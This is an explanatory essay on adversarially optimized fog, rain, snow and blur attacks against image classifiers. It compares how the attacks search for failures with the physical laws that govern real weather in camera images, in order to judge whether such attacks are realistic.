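# Physical plausibility of adversarially optimized fog, rain, snow and blur

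## How a weather effect becomes an adversarial attack, and what "plausible" can mean

Adversarially optimized weather is fog, rain, snow or blur that a program adds to a photograph and a search procedure adjusts until a computer-vision model makes a mistake. Researchers use it to test image classifiers (models that assign a label such as "harbor" or "stop sign" to a picture), steering models for cars, and systems that sort satellite photographs. The search usually finds a failure in a model without special training. The practical importance of that failure depends on whether such weather could occur in the real world. Papers often describe the weather as "plausible", a word with more than one meaning.

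### From one photograph to a set of foggy ones

A renderer is a program that takes a clean image and some weather settings and draws the image in that weather. Here x is the clean image, and δ is the latent variables, the numbers inside the renderer that the attack may change. The foggy image is A(x, δ).

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers of aerial and satellite images that uses such a renderer. The attack starts with a fog mask C, a grid of values between 0 and 1 with the same dimensions as the photograph x. It fills the mask with six layers of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics for clouds and smoke, with each layer twice as fine and half as strong as the one before. It then whitens the mask slightly, F = 0.8·C + 0.2, and blends it into the photograph, A = 0.6·F + 0.4·x.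 For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.30 and the mask value there is 0.50, the fog layer is 0.60 and the pixel becomes 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48. The latent variables are the mask values themselves, roughly 150,000 for a picture 224 pixels square.

An attack needs a limit, or it could paint over the photograph entirely. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built early fog and snow attacks with such limits, and an enlarged later version of that paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, gives the general form. The perturbation set of a photograph x, meaning all the images the attack may produce from it, is

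{A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

The bars denote a norm, which measures the overall size of δ. For some effects the norm is the largest single entry, and for others it is the square root of the summed squares. ε is the limit on this norm. For fog at the middle of their three strengths, Kaufmann and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for every variable. This value is on the program's own scale and has no physical unit such as meters of visibility.

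If the renderer just adds δ to the pixels, so that A(x, δ) = x + δ, the same formula describes a norm-bounded attack, which may change any pixel as long as the total change stays under the limit. A weather attack therefore differs from ordinary pixel noise only in A. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) keeps the formula but replaces the hand-written renderer with a neural network generator trained on pairs of clean and altered images.

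### Drawing settings by chance, and searching for them

An image can be picked from the set by drawing the weather settings at random (random weather) or by searching for settings that make a particular model fail (optimized weather).

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for pixel noise, and Kaufmann and colleagues run it on latent variables. It goes like this:

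1. Pick starting settings δ at random within the limit, render the picture and run the model on it. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.
2. Work out the gradient, which gives for every latent variable the direction of change that would raise the loss. This requires access to the model's internal weights and a renderer that calculus can pass through.
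3. Move every latent variable a small step in its loss-raising direction.
4. If the new δ exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest δ that does not (the projection). Then render again and repeat.

Each step applies the update δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection. Kaufmann and colleagues run 80 steps for fog and 100 for snow. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss when the aim is only to make the model wrong.

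The method can miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the results clustered tightly, which suggests that the search gets close to the worst case, though they concede that isolated worse points may exist. They tested pixel noise on small images of digits and objects, and a snow renderer may well have a rougher loss landscape. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an approximate search gives a bound in the wrong direction. Finding a fog that makes the model fail proves that the set contains one, but the set may still contain one if the search finds none.

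### Average case and worst case

Suppose a team renders each of 1,000 photographs in 100 random fogs, and the model mislabels 2,000 of the 100,000 pictures (these numbers are invented). The team then runs the optimizer once on each photograph, with the same renderer and the same limit, and for 970 of them it finds a fog that makes the model mislabel the picture. The model's accuracy is 98% in random fog and 3% in optimized fog.

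Both figures are correct. The first is average-case accuracy, which measures how often the model is right when the random sampler picks the fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as the probability of a correct answer averaged over a distribution of corruptions. The second is worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs for which the search found no fog in the set that makes the model fail. It is worst-case only over the weather, since it still averages over ordinary photographs.

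The 2% average does not show how the errors are distributed across photographs. If every photograph fails in about 2 fogs out of 100, a hundred random draws would turn up a failure for some 87% of photographs, and the optimizer would mostly be a faster way to find failures that random sampling would also find. The average would be the same if 20 photographs failed in every fog and the other 980 never failed in their hundred draws. In that case, 950 of the optimizer's 970 failures would be fogs that the sampler seldom or never produces.

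A result from Kaufmann and colleagues supports the second picture. Averaged over eight effects, of which only snow is a weather effect, a randomized search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. If failing settings were at all common, a thousand tries would have found them. The gap is even wider for snow alone. On 1,000 test images, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 75.2% on clean pictures, 74.8% in random snow and 3.1% in optimized snow.

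The fog attack on satellite images is similar. Zhuang and colleagues report that most of their eight classifiers kept over 90% of their clean accuracy under unoptimized fog at the strength described above. Optimized fog at that strength changed the prediction for 96.8% of previously correct images in one collection and 99.96% in the other. The two fogs differ little. Each of the 20 search steps moves a mask value by 1/255, and blending passes on 48% of that, so the search shifts no color value by more than about 10 of its 255 levels from where the same random fog, smoothed the same way, would have left it. Most of the whiteness in a misclassified image is therefore fog of the kind the classifiers usually handle.

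The two measures do not rank models alike, so one cannot stand in for the other. In the tests of Kaufmann and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% when the settings of the eight effects were random and 1.6% when they were optimized, while a version trained to resist pixel noise scored 43.2% and 13.9%. Part of the second model's weakness on random settings comes from its lower accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against 76.1%. The same disagreement appears among single inputs. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) reports that the inputs most robust to adversarial changes are not the same as those most robust to natural ones.

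Neither measure accounts for how often different weather conditions occur in a real climate. The random sampler draws fogs at frequencies its programmer chose, so 2% of random fogs does not necessarily correspond to 2% of foggy mornings.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

When a paper calls its optimized weather plausible, it may be making any of three claims.

An image is physically possible if some real arrangement of air, water, light and camera would produce it. It is visually believable if people take it for real weather, or cannot tell it from weather rendered with random settings. It is probable if the conditions it shows occur often enough in use to matter for the failure rate. A probable image must also be possible, but believability doesn't follow from either, because it depends on what viewers know and how closely they look.

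In a night photograph of snowfall taken with a flash, flakes close to the lens appear as large, pale, translucent discs. Such pictures are physically possible, and common for anyone who uses a flash in snow, but they would look implausible to many people, who would guess that someone had edited the photo or that the lens was dirty.

A rendered street can look foggy at a glance even if the fog lies slightly thicker over each bar of a railing than over the wall visible between the bars. For the picture to be real, droplets would have to hang in the air in stripes that line up with the bars from exactly that camera position. The image is therefore believable but impossible in moving air. An optimizer with a separate setting for every pixel can easily produce it, because nothing in the set {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε} rules it out unless the renderer does.

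A weather effect can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Thick snow falling on a palm-lined Mediterranean beach breaks no law of physics and could fool most people, but it is so unlikely that the maker of a beach-safety camera there loses little by ignoring it. At a ski resort, equally thick snow is probable. Only this third sense of "plausible" depends on where and when someone uses the system.

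Each claim needs different evidence: optics and measurements of real weather for possibility, experiments with viewers for believability, and weather records for probability. The literature does not always distinguish these claims. Zhuang and colleagues call their fog "physically plausible" because Perlin noise has the smooth, many-scaled look of real fog, which is mostly an argument about appearance. *fakeWeather* (2022) presents an attack that lays rain, snow and hail patterns over an image as if they were on the camera lens. It calls the result "a plausible input" to the model because the patterns are based on real weather images, which is also an argument from resemblance.

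Wong and Kolter propose two tests for a perturbation set that a generator has learned. The "necessary subset" test checks whether the set contains something very close to each real altered image. The "sufficient likelihood" test checks whether random draws from the set give real alterations a high probability. They recommend the first for worst-case attacks and the second for generating training data. Both tests check that the set includes real effects, but not that everything in it is realistic. A set of all possible pictures would pass the first test perfectly. This gap matters particularly for weather attacks, because an optimizer picks the most damaging member of the set, whether or not it is realistic.

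### Recognizable is a different test from realistic

Papers state a fourth requirement, label preservation, more often than the other three, and readers easily confuse it with them. It means that people can still see what the image shows, so a different answer from the model is an error. Kang and colleagues include it in their definition of an attack, which must not change the true label in the eyes of a human. OpenAI's summary of the same project, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), advises choosing the largest range of distortion at which images are "still human-recognizable".

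If people can still label an attacked image correctly, the damage to it is limited, but that doesn't show that the weather in it is realistic. One of the effects that Kaufmann and colleagues optimize, called Wood, overlays the photograph with concentric rings like the grain of a plank. Human raters still chose the right label for 91.4% of these pictures, compared with 90.0% for optimized snow and 95.4% for clean photographs. Since the rings are clearly not a natural event, the similar score for snow is not evidence that the snow is realistic.

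Gilmer and colleagues draw this distinction in their catalog of what attackers need. A "content-preserving" change is acceptable however obvious it is, as long as the content survives. In their example, a pirate streaming a boxing match crops or re-films it to get past an automatic copyright filter, and the viewers don't mind. A "non-suspicious" input has to look real to a human observer, which is close to visual believability.

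The two can also come apart the other way. Fog dense enough to hide a traffic light completely is possible, believable and in some valleys probable, but a classifier that misses the light in such a picture has made no error that a person looking at the same picture would avoid. (The car may still be in danger. That is a reason to slow down, and a classifier's accuracy score does not register it.)

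### A worst case without an attacker

These distinctions would matter less if an attacker were choosing the weather. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. An attacker who can use any perturbation in a set needs only one that works. Gilmer and colleagues cite a model whose error rate on an artificial dataset was below one in a hundred million, yet an adversary could still reliably find errors.

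*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) describes weather conditions as capable of acting like "natural adversaries" for steering models. The phrase is fair as a reason to test in fog, but nobody controls fog, and it does not search for a model's weak spot. Suppose a camera system classifies ten independent images a second, and one image in a hundred million causes an error. Without an attacker, the system errs about once in 2,800 hours of use, but an attacker who controls the input can cause an error at any time. The risk from optimized weather should be calculated as in the case without an attacker, which requires knowing whether the failing condition can exist and how often it occurs, and the optimizer does not provide that information.

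## What physics fixes about fog, rain, snow and blur in a camera image

An image of bad weather is physically possible only if it fits a few laws that connect the weather, the scene and the camera. Most are short enough to check by hand. They are approximations, some of them rough, so an image can deviate slightly from one and still show real weather.

Garg and Nayar's *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop* divides weather into steady (fog, mist, haze) and dynamic (rain, hail, snow). Fog droplets measure 1 to 10 micrometers, too small for a camera to resolve individually, so each pixel records the combined effect of many droplets. Raindrops are about a thousand times wider, and a camera can capture them individually.

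### Fog

Fog changes a photograph in two ways. Droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the lens, and they scatter daylight toward the lens from every point along the way. The standard formula adds the two:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

I is the brightness a pixel records in fog, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object in meters, and β is the attenuation coefficient per meter, which is larger in thicker fog. I, J, t and d vary from pixel to pixel, while β and A are constant across the image. Red, green and blue share one β because fog scatters all visible wavelengths about equally (*SynFog*, 2024). *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog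 for Object Detection* (2026) still uses this old model in this form to draw fog on driving scenes.

Meteorologists describe fog by visibility, which can be converted to the attenuation coefficient β. The meteorological optical range is the distance d at which transmission, exp(−β·d), has dropped to 0.05, so d = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) points out that fog by definition means a visibility below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per meter, and anything thinner is haze or mist.

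At β = 0.03 per meter, visibility is about 100 m. The table uses this value for a dark car (brightness 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1) on a lighter road (0.40), with A = 0.80.

| Distance | Transmission | Brightness of the car | Car–road difference, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.20 | 51 |
| 20 m | 0.55 | 0.47 | 28 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.67 | 11 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 2.5 |

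The last column is the one that matters for recognition. Fog multiplies every difference between neighboring surfaces at the same distance by t, whatever the value of A, so at 100 m only a faint trace of the car remains in the data.

The formula also rules out fog that is slightly thicker over the bars of the railing than over the wall behind. The wall is farther away, so its light crosses more fog, and the fog must look thicker between the bars. A sharp edge in the fog is plausible only where the distance jumps, with the thicker fog on the farther side.

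Drawing fog this way requires the distance to everything in the picture, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Sakaridis and colleagues start from pairs of photographs taken by two cameras side by side and compute depth from the shift between them. They then fill the gaps by fitting small planes to patches of the image, convert depth to distance, compute t, and smooth the result using the clear photograph as a guide. A small flaw in the rendered fog can come from an error in the depth map. *SynFog* mentions holes and abrupt jumps in earlier synthetic images that came from poor depth maps.

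Real fog is often patchy, and then the formula's β·d has to be replaced by the sum of β over every meter of the line of sight. Sakaridis and colleagues call uniform fog a strong assumption, but argue that the images can stand in well for real ones if the transmission map is accurate. Models they trained on the synthetic fog did better on 101 real photographs of foggy driving. This shows that the images are useful for training, but not that a camera could have taken each of them.

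At night, A is not constant. Street lamps light up the fog around them, and headlights light the fog directly in front of the car, so the veil can be brightest where the formula predicts the least veil. Sakaridis and colleagues limit their model to daytime for this reason.

The formula also describes light, whereas an image file stores numbers that the camera has already processed. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), an imaging study with artificial fog in a box 114 mm deep, uses the formula only to motivate its fog simulator. The study did not separately calibrate the display, the camera response, the exposure or the brightness of the fog, so it does not compute t or β from its images. Outdoor fog with 100 m visibility would remove about 0.3% of the light over 114 mm, so a visible effect in such a chamber requires fog far denser than any on a road.

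### Rain

Rain requires a count of drops before it requires any optics. Marshall and Palmer (1948), in *The Distribution of Raindrops with Size*, measured the marks that drops left on dyed filter paper in Ottawa in the summer of 1946, and fitted an exponential curve:

N(D) = N₀·exp(−Λ·D)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic meter of air for each millimeter of diameter around D. In the units of Northern Vermont University's *Rainfall Estimation*, N₀ is 8,000 per cubic meter per millimeter in any rain, and Λ = 4.1·R^(−0.21) per millimeter, where R is the rainfall rate in millimeters per hour. Heavier rain flattens the curve, so a larger share of the drops are big.

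At 10 mm per hour, Λ is 2.53 and the total count, N₀/Λ, is about 3,200 drops per cubic meter. Only about 250 of these are wider than 1 mm, and 20 are wider than 2 mm. The total is too high for real rain, because Marshall and Palmer found fewer drops below about 1.5 mm than their curve predicts. *Model for optical forward scattering by nonspherical raindrops* describes the exponential shape as an average over many field measurements, and a single shower can differ from it. The law is still among the most used in rain rendering, according to *Learning from Rendering* (2025). The four Ottawa curves stop at 23 mm per hour, so a renderer that uses this law for a cloudburst extrapolates well beyond those records.

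Rain rates in mm per hour are more reliable than verbal descriptions of how hard it is raining. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) calls 10 mm per hour moderate and anything above 50 heavy, and says that rates above 200 usually last only minutes outside the tropics. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extends that work and describes 100 mm per hour as a typical autumn shower.

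A falling raindrop leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. Its speed is easy to look up because it falls at its terminal velocity, the speed at which air resistance balances its weight. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Terminal fall velocity* treats drops as always at that speed. *降水粒子の落下速度について* ("On the Falling Velocity of Precipitation Particles"; Kajikawa, 1974) reprints the standard laboratory values of 4.0 m/s for a 1 mm drop, 6.5 m/s for 2 mm and 9.1 m/s for 5 mm. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026), which presents a rain renderer for driving simulation, fits a curve to outdoor measurements that gives 5.7 m/s for the 2 mm drop, so the speed is uncertain by roughly a tenth.

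The length of a raindrop's streak is the drop's speed times the exposure time. A 2 mm drop falls 6.5 cm during a 10 ms exposure. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's size in pixels is 1,000 times its real size divided by its distance. At 5 m, the streak is therefore 13 pixels long and 0.4 pixels wide. The drop is one pixel wide at 2 m, which is the focal length times the drop's diameter.

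The streak is faint because the drop spends only a moment in front of each point on its path. Wang and colleagues give the streak's opacity as D/(V·T), where V is the fall speed and T the exposure time, which comes to 3% for the 2 mm drop. If the drop has brightness 0.80 and the wall behind it 0.30, the streak brightens the wall by about 4 steps out of 255 at distances up to 2 m, and by about 1.6 steps at 5 m, where it fills less than half of each pixel. With an exposure of 1 ms, the same drop leaves a streak a tenth as long and ten times as opaque.

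Multiplying the two formulas shows that a streak's length times its opacity equals the drop's diameter at any shutter speed. A streak 20 cm long and half opaque would need a drop 10 cm wide.

The bright value of 0.80 comes from the optics of the drop. Garg and Nayar showed that a raindrop acts as a wide-angle lens, gathering light from almost half of its surroundings, so its brightness hardly depends on what is directly behind it. They checked this by filming drops falling in front of a panel with six stripes of different grays, under an overcast sky. Outdoor rain therefore mostly brightens the image, and it is easiest to see against dark surfaces.

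Columbia University researchers measured the visibility of rain at exposures from 8 to 125 ms and found that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the exposure time. This is because a longer exposure fades each streak in proportion to the exposure time but also puts more streaks over each pixel, and the random variation in their sum offsets part of the fading. Visibility also depends on the aperture and on where the lens is focused.

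The number of streaks to expect depends on how many drops cover at least one pixel. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that, for the camera that took a widely used set of driving photographs, only 1.24% of drops do so in rain of 50 mm per hour, and 0.7% at 5 mm per hour. The drop-size law gives a similar estimate for the 1,000-pixel focal length. A drop of D millimeters covers at least one pixel out to D meters, and if the image is 1,000 pixels square, the camera sees D³/3 cubic meters of air within that distance. Summing over all drop sizes at 10 mm per hour gives about 390 such drops in view at any instant, nearly nine in ten of them within 2 m of the camera.

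The remaining drops act together like thin fog. Tremblay and colleagues render them as a separate layer with transmission exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rain rate in mm per hour and d is the distance. The distance must be in kilometers, because in meters the formula would reduce visibility in moderate rain to 2 m. Visibility is then about 2 km at 10 mm per hour and about 700 m at 50 mm per hour, so heavy rain obscures distant objects about as much as light fog does.

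### Snow

A snowflake is wider and falls more slowly than a raindrop that holds the same amount of water. Magono and Nakamura's formula, which Kajikawa reprints, gives a flake's fall speed as 330·(σ − ρ)^(1/4) centimeters per second, where σ is the density of the flake and ρ that of air, both in grams per cubic centimeter. A flake 1 cm wide with a hundredth of the density of water falls at about 1 m/s. It would melt into a drop 2.2 mm wide, which would fall more than six times as fast.

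A snowflake's size is a poor predictor of its fall speed. Single crystals with branching arms fall at about 0.35 m/s whatever their width, and the speed of clumped flakes depends more on shape and density than on width. Meteorologists therefore usually express a flake's size as the diameter of the drop it would form on melting, and fit the same kind of exponential curve to these diameters as to those of raindrops. A renderer that uses melted diameters as visible diameters will draw flakes several times too small.

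In a 10 ms exposure the 1 cm flake moves 1 cm, about its own width, so it appears as a slightly stretched blob and blocks much of what lies behind it. Snow falling in still air leaves hardly any streaks at ordinary shutter speeds, but wind and camera motion add some. Most flakes also swing or flutter as they fall, so their paths are harder to predict than those of raindrops.

A snowflake's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, while the volume of air in view out to a given distance grows with the cube of that distance. If snow fills the air evenly, the number of flakes that look wider than some width w is therefore proportional to 1/w³, whatever the mix of real flake sizes. For every flake wider than 10 pixels, there should be about seven between 5 and 10 pixels wide. Flakes very close to the lens go out of focus and look larger, and a nearby wall hides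 the far ones, so the rule is only approximate for the widest and narrowest flakes. A picture with many large flakes and almost no small ones in front of an open landscape still violates the rule badly.

### Blur

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, and the grid of weights is the kernel. Each weight is the share of the exposure during which light from that neighbor fell on the pixel, so the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. They lie along a single connected curve, usually short and nearly straight, that the image traced across the sensor while the shutter was open.

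A camera looking out of the side window of a car at 54 km/h moves 15 cm during a 10 ms exposure, which smears a signpost 10 m away over 15 pixels and a building 50 m away over 3. If the camera instead turns by half a degree during the exposure, everything in view smears by about 9 pixels, whatever its distance. A single blur kernel for the whole image is therefore a fair model of a small camera rotation but a poor model of the view from a vehicle moving along a street. An object that moves on its own, such as a cyclist, has its own kernel.

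Defocus follows a different rule. Tremblay and colleagues use the textbook formula for the circle of confusion, the disc into which an out-of-focus point spreads. Its diameter is

C = |d − s|·f² / (d·(s − f)·N)

with d the distance to the object, s the distance on which the lens is focused, f the focal length and N the f-number (a smaller number means a wider aperture). A lens of 6 mm at f/2, focused at 6 m, on a sensor with 6-micrometer pixels, spreads a point at 1 m over 2.5 pixels. At 2 m it spreads it over one pixel, and for objects at any distance beyond the focus the disc never exceeds half a pixel. Such a camera cannot blur a distant truck heavily while it is in focus at 6 m. Since C grows with the square of f, long lenses allow much more.

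Real cameras depart somewhat from these rules. Many sharpen pictures automatically, which has the effect of negative weights and leaves thin halos along edges. Many sensors also read the image row by row, so the path at the top of a picture can differ from the path at the bottom. A street lamp too bright for the sensor leaves a solid white trail, but a program that blurs the finished photograph draws a gray one because the file doesn't record how bright the lamp was.

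### Constraints that the laws share

Uniform daytime fog has two free numbers, β and A, or four if the fog has a tint. The fog attack on satellite images by Zhuang and colleagues adjusts about 150,000. Two can be enough to cause errors. In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, Ozdag, Raj and colleagues added depth-based fog to street photographs, with one setting for thickness and one for ambient light, and the Inception classifier's label for one photograph changed from "minivan" to "fountain". They list 62 photographs whose label changed, at four thicknesses and three light levels. They do not report how many photographs kept their label, and their thickness setting has no unit that converts to visibility, so the result shows that fog of this two-number form can cause errors but not how often it does.

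Simulating rain or snow in an image requires a precipitation rate, a wind, an exposure time and a position for every particle. Any arrangement of particles is physically possible, but in real weather the arrangement is random and doesn't depend on the scene behind it. An optimizer that chooses the positions can therefore produce an image that is physically possible but so unlikely that nobody would ever take it.

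In uniform fog, the transmission t at one distance fixes it at every other. Transmission at 100 m is the transmission at 20 m raised to the fifth power, so if t is 0.55 at 20 m, it is 0.05 at 100 m. This relation need not hold in patchy fog, but transmission along any one line of sight still cannot increase with distance.

Video adds constraints that a single photograph doesn't show. In the fog of the worked example, a car that approaches an object 50 m away at 54 km/h covers half a meter between frames at 30 frames per second, and transmission rises from 0.223 to 0.227. A fog that causes an error in one frame is therefore nearly unchanged in the next. A 2 mm raindrop falls 22 cm in the same interval, or 43 pixels at a distance of 5 m. Rain brightens a pixel for a single frame, which Columbia University researchers use to detect it in video. The drops remain in the scene, however. Wang and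 colleagues move each one by its velocity times the frame interval, so the positions chosen for the first frame largely determine those in the next several. Drops on the lens can stay in one place for seconds.

Weather also changes surfaces and lighting. Rain wets the road, which then reflects lights and cars, and it comes with clouds and dimmer light. Tremblay and colleagues say their physical renderer leaves out wetness, reflections and clouds, and they add these with a neural network trained on rainy photographs. Wang and colleagues similarly use formulas for the drops and a trained image generator for the look of the street. The most careful renderers therefore use measured laws for drops but rely on learned resemblance for wet surfaces. Thick fog usually washes out hard shadows, so a sunlit street with crisp shadows and 100 m visibility is suspect even if every pixel fits the fog formula.

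A camera's exposure control links the brightness of a scene to the appearance of rain in it. When clouds darken the scene, the camera compensates, often by keeping the shutter open longer, which makes each rain streak longer and fainter. An image with short, bright streaks over a dim street is therefore plausible only if the camera used a fixed short exposure or the rain was lit by a flash or headlights.

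## What attacks are free to change, compared with real weather

An attack can enforce only the physics that its renderer models. If the renderer doesn't include distance, drop size or shutter speed, even a tight limit on the latent variables cannot keep them realistic. The widely used attacks omit different physical quantities, and the number of values the optimizer can change per picture ranges from zero to several hundred thousand.

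### Fog

The best-known fog attack is part of ImageNet-UA, a set of tests for image classifiers. Kang and colleagues described six attacks in the 2020 version. Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the set in 2023 around eight core attacks and moved fog to a list of extras.

Both versions draw fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a graphics method from 1982. It starts with a coarse grid of brightness values. The center of each square gets the average of the four corners plus an offset, and the midpoint of each edge gets the average of its neighbors plus another offset. The algorithm then repeats this on a grid twice as fine, with smaller offsets, until every pixel has a value. Random offsets produce a soft, cloudy texture, but in the attack, the offsets are latent variables that the optimizer sets.

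Neither version gives the number of these variables, but the algorithm largely determines it. Every grid point except the starting corners gets one offset, and the smallest suitable grid for a 224-by-224-pixel image is 256 by 256. That makes about 66,000 variables, compared with two for uniform daytime fog.

Random fog generated this way uses as many numbers as the optimized fog, and real patchy fog would need more because every parcel of air has its own density. The count alone therefore doesn't make the attack's fog unreal. But real air mixes, so neighboring parcels have similar densities, and those densities don't depend on a classifier's weaknesses. The shrinking offsets give the attack's fog some of the same smoothness. If they halve at each of the eight levels, an offset at the finest level has 1/128 of the range of one at the coarsest. The optimizer can easily move a bank of fog across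 the picture, but it has much less control over a single pixel.

More seriously, the grid contains no information about distance, even when one pixel shows a curb at 5 m and the next a hillside at 500 m. In real fog with 100 m visibility, 86% of the curb's light would reach the camera and the hillside would vanish. Diamond-square fog covers both almost equally, and the attack can make it thicker over the curb if that raises the loss.

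The attack on satellite images by Zhuang and colleagues treats distance roughly correctly, but not brightness or color. Its renderer keeps 40% of the photograph at every pixel, a transmission of 0.4 everywhere, which is reasonable for a camera looking straight down because all the ground is about equally far away. However, the optimizer sets the brightness of the fog separately for every pixel and every color. In real air, a thicker patch of fog is brighter over dark ground and also hides more of it. In this renderer, the fog can brighten from one pixel to the next without hiding more of the ground. It can also be slightly redder at one pixel than at its neighbor, although real droplets scatter all visible colors about equally.

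### Two neighboring pixels

Suppose an attack that can set each pixel separately draws fog over a dark car 20 m away, and gives two neighboring pixels on the car's door transmissions of 0.55 and 0.22. Solving t = exp(−β·d) for β gives 0.030 and 0.076 per meter along the two lines of sight. The fog is then 2.5 times as dense along the second line as along the first, and visibility is 100 m along the first and 40 m along the second. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the two lines are 2 cm apart at the car and closer together nearer the camera.

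A wisp of thick fog could explain the difference only if it had a very odd shape. If all the extra fog were in the last meter before the car, where the lines of sight are farthest apart, visibility inside the wisp would be about 3 m. The wisp's edge would have to be less than 2 cm wide and point straight at the camera for the whole meter.

With the brightness values used earlier (0.20 for the car and 0.80 for the atmospheric light), the two pixels have brightnesses of 0.47 and 0.67, a difference of 50 steps out of 255. The true edge between the car and the road has a contrast of only 28 steps in the thinner of the two fogs, so the attack creates a false edge on the door almost twice as strong as the car's outline.

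Real fog varies over centimeters, so some difference between neighboring pixels is natural. As a rough estimate, if the density varies independently by 50% from one 2 cm parcel of air to the next, a 20 m line of sight crosses 1,000 parcels and most of the variation cancels, leaving 50% divided by √1000, or 1.6%. Neighboring pixels would then differ by about one step out of 255. Larger eddies add little to this difference because they cover both lines of sight at once.

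A tight limit would rule out the extreme transmissions in this example, but even a difference of 10 steps between the two pixels would require about a fifth more fog along one line than along the other.

### Snow

In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues place snowflakes at random points in the picture and optimize their brightness and direction. The brightness values initially follow an exponential distribution, with many faint flakes and a few bright ones. Marshall and Palmer's law for raindrops is also exponential, but it describes diameters, and Kang and colleagues chose their distribution to make the renderer fast and differentiable, so that a gradient can pass through it. The search then adjusts the brightness values, which may no longer follow an exponential distribution.

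Real snowflakes fall without regard to the scene behind them. Placing an attack's flakes at random imitates this, but it constrains the attack less than it seems to, because an optimizer that controls brightness can fade out any flake that doesn't help the attack. Given enough random candidates, it can leave visible only the flakes that cross, for example, a dog's eyes and muzzle. Kang and colleagues observed that the flakes became fainter during the search, and that this light snow exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

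The 2023 version starts from a tensor (a block of numbers) that is mostly zeros. Each non-zero entry becomes a flake. The optimizer sets its value, and a filter spreads it into a small shape. Kaufmann and colleagues no longer mention the optimizer setting direction, so the attack has one free number per flake. If the same filter is applied to the whole image, all flakes also come out about equally wide, whereas real snow in open air should show about eight times as many flakes wider than 5 pixels as flakes wider than 10.

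Neither ImageNet-UA snow attack models snowfall rate, wind, exposure time or distance, so a flake can be bright without being large or close.

### Masks on the lens

*fakeWeather* does no optimization. Its masks depend only on image size, and it applies the same mask to every image. It counts as an attack because it is meant to make the model fail, but it needs no access to the model or its outputs.

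The simulated rain consists of light gray pixels in small crosses, pairs and vertical lines, with the crosses concentrated in the bottom corners, where the makers had noticed drops collecting. Snow consists of single near-white pixels, and hail of clusters of eight. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels square. At that size, the published recipe for snow turns 151 of the 1,024 pixels near-white, in alternate rows and at every third or sixth position along a row.

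Real flakes don't land on a grid. The recipe also makes the snow denser across the middle of the picture, because photographs show more flakes near the horizon. That is true of distant flakes in the air, but the masks are supposed to show dirt on the lens, and where dirt lands on a lens doesn't depend on the horizon.

A one-pixel mark is about the right size for a raindrop. A 2 mm drop on a windshield 10 cm in front of the 1,000-pixel camera is 20 pixels wide before blurring. Shrinking an image from 1,000 pixels square to 32 merges each block of about 31 by 31 pixels into one, and the drop covers a third of that block. The new pixel should therefore still get two-thirds of its color from the scene, but the mask replaces it completely. The mask's color is also fixed, whereas a real drop gathers its light from the surroundings and would be darker at dusk.

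The reported success rates range from 30% to 82.5% across three networks and three kinds of weather, but they include wrong answers that the network also gives on the clean picture. CapsNet, the network most resistant to snow, got 30% of the 200 snowy test pictures wrong, and it normally gets about 20% of clean ones wrong.

Choosing pixels separately for each picture let an earlier attack nearly match the snow mask in the same tests while changing about one-fiftieth as many pixels. The earlier attack searches for the positions and colors of three pixels, 15 numbers in all, and it succeeded on 79% of pictures against ResNet-32, one of the three networks. The snow mask, which uses no search, reached 79.5%.

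### Blur

Blur offers the most free settings. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) first let the optimizer choose a separate kernel for every pixel. Each kernel can have at most 15 nonzero weights, which must sum to one, and the largest must belong to the pixel itself. This leaves up to 14 free weights per pixel, or about 700,000 for a 224 × 224 image. Blur from straight camera shake has two free settings, the length and direction of the smear.

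Real blur also obeys the first of these rules, which limits what the attack can change. In a perfectly even patch of sky, every weighted average equals the original value, so the attack cannot change anything there. Unlike real blur, the attack does not require neighboring pixels on the same object to share the same motion.

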